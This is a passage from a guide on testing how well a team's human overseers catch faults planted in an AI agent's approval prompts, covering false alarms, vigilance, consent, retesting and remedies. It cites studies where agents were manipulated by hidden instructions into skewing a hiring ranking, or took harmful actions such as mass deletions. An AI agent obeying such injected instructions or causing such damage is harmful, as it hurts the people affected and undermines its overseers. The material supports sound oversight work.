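The shop must choose the version in advance and not repeat the test until the team passes. Overseers with a true rate of 90% who took the 29-fault test five times would have about a 21% chance of getting at least one perfect score.

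The false alarm rate needs its own test. If the overseers refuse no more than four of 100 harmless requests, the shop can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 10%.

This arithmetic holds only if the overseers are equally likely to catch each fault and one catch doesn't affect the next. Real faults differ a lot in how hard they are to catch. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 8% of the silent defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%. The shop's result would therefore apply only to the mix of faults and people it tested. If it tested 29 versions of the wrong-database fault, it still wouldn't know how often its overseers catch missing backups.

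### Rare faults and overseers who expect a test

With two real prompts a week, the shop would see about 104 a year. Adding 29 harmful ones over the year would make more than a fifth of all prompts harmful, instead of one in 100. That would make the harmful prompts easier to spot, because people are better at finding things they see often. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches in a mobile game about airport security and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items.

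Even one uneventful task may make people less vigilant. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the two groups had partly different tasks, though the difference remained after adjustment for task difficulty.

People may also be more careful than usual when they know they are being tested. Pistillo and colleagues warn that seeded tests probably overstate detection in real work for this reason. The shop can estimate the effect by announcing some tests and not others. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI judgment in science, similarly compares a neutral condition with an announced audit. If developers caught 28 of 30 faults in an announced test but 15 of 30 in an unannounced one, they could evidently recognise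 the faults but often were not looking for them.

A small team could run its main test in practice sessions on a copy of the system, then plant one fault a month in real work. Twelve faults a year are too few to prove a 90% catch rate, but catching eight or fewer would be a warning, because a team with a true rate of 90% would do that poorly only about 3% of the time. The planted faults may also help keep developers alert, so their catch rate could drop if the team stopped planting them.

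### Deceiving colleagues fairly

Planting a fault deceives the colleague who has to answer it. The shop can make this fairer by telling developers, before they join the rota, that some prompts will be tests, without saying which. It should get their agreement, explain each test as soon as they have answered, and never stage a false emergency at night. Prior notice may make developers more careful and so raise the measured rate somewhat, but secret tests could make them stop trusting the shop.

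The results should not count against individuals. A developer who sees three seeded faults a year and catches half of such faults on average has a one in eight chance of catching all three, while one who averages 90% has about a 27% chance of missing at least one. Ranking colleagues on such numbers would mostly reward luck and give them a reason to refuse anything doubtful.

Developers must also treat every prompt as real. A developer who thinks a prompt is probably the test might approve a dangerous command just to see what happens. For the same reason, a pull request with a planted fault needs an automatic block on merging, so that a reviewer's mistake does not put the fault into the shop's software.

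### When to test again

A catch rate applies only to the agent, prompt, team and workload for which it was measured. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* does not settle how often to repeat a test, but mentions system updates and staff changes as possible occasions. The shop should also test again when it redesigns the prompt or when the number of prompts rises well beyond what it tested. A better model may make fewer but subtler mistakes, so the old seeded faults may no longer resemble the real ones.

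A sudden surge can overwhelm a process that passed its test at a normal workload. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that produces 5,000 alerts at a company whose staff review about 50 a week. At that pace, the backlog would take almost two years to clear, although staff would presumably work faster in an emergency. The shop's limit of five prompts a day also needs a plan for surges, such as pausing the agent at the sixth prompt.

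Seeded faults also cover only mistakes that somebody thought of. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends tracking real defects people later find in AI-generated work, along with their severity, how long they took to find, and what kind of human review the work had received. If the shop discovers in March that an agent damaged records in January, it should add that kind of fault to the next test.

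### What to change after a failure

*Are You Sure?* (2026) suggests that telling people to pay more attention would not be enough to fix a failed test. In its experiment, 303 people worked with AI agents that the researchers had manipulated, for instance with a hidden instruction that changed a ranking of job applicants. When participants saw one warning at the start, they noticed something unusual in 8.6% of cases. A reminder beside every answer raised this to 20%, and an alert that interrupted them when the output was suspicious raised it to 25%.

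Showing people their own misses may work better. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain some of the increase.

The shop can use the pattern of misses to decide what to change. If developers miss faults even in an announced test, the prompt is probably unclear. If they miss them only when they don't expect a test, there may be too many prompts. *Approve What, Exactly?* reports a simulation of tired approvers in which fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones were those that mattered. The shop should therefore remove the prompts for harmless commands and keep the ones for deletions.

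If most of the misses involve the wrong database, the shop should tighten the sandbox so that scripts for test data cannot reach the live database. Developers would then no longer have to spot that fault. If the misses involve large deletions, smaller tasks would help. If an agent may change at most 50 records per command, one mistaken approval cannot delete 12,000 accounts, and a developer can look through 50 records.

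Reversible actions protect the shop even when the overseer misses something, provided someone notices the damage and undoes it. Wu and colleagues tested agents on a file system that let them reverse their own changes. The agent reversed something in 66 of 102 dangerous runs, and three of those 66 ended in harm. It reversed nothing in the other 36 runs, of which 33 ended in harm. The shop should therefore practise restoring its backups and compare the number of records every night, so that it finds a bad deletion while the backup still exists.

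The shop can also add another check, such as an automated approver that sees the results of a trial run. It should then run the seeded test on the whole process, because a second check adds little if it misses the same faults as the first. After any of these changes, the team needs a new set of faults, since the developers will remember the old ones. If the process still fails, the shop should remove the agent's access to live records and have a developer make the deletions by hand.
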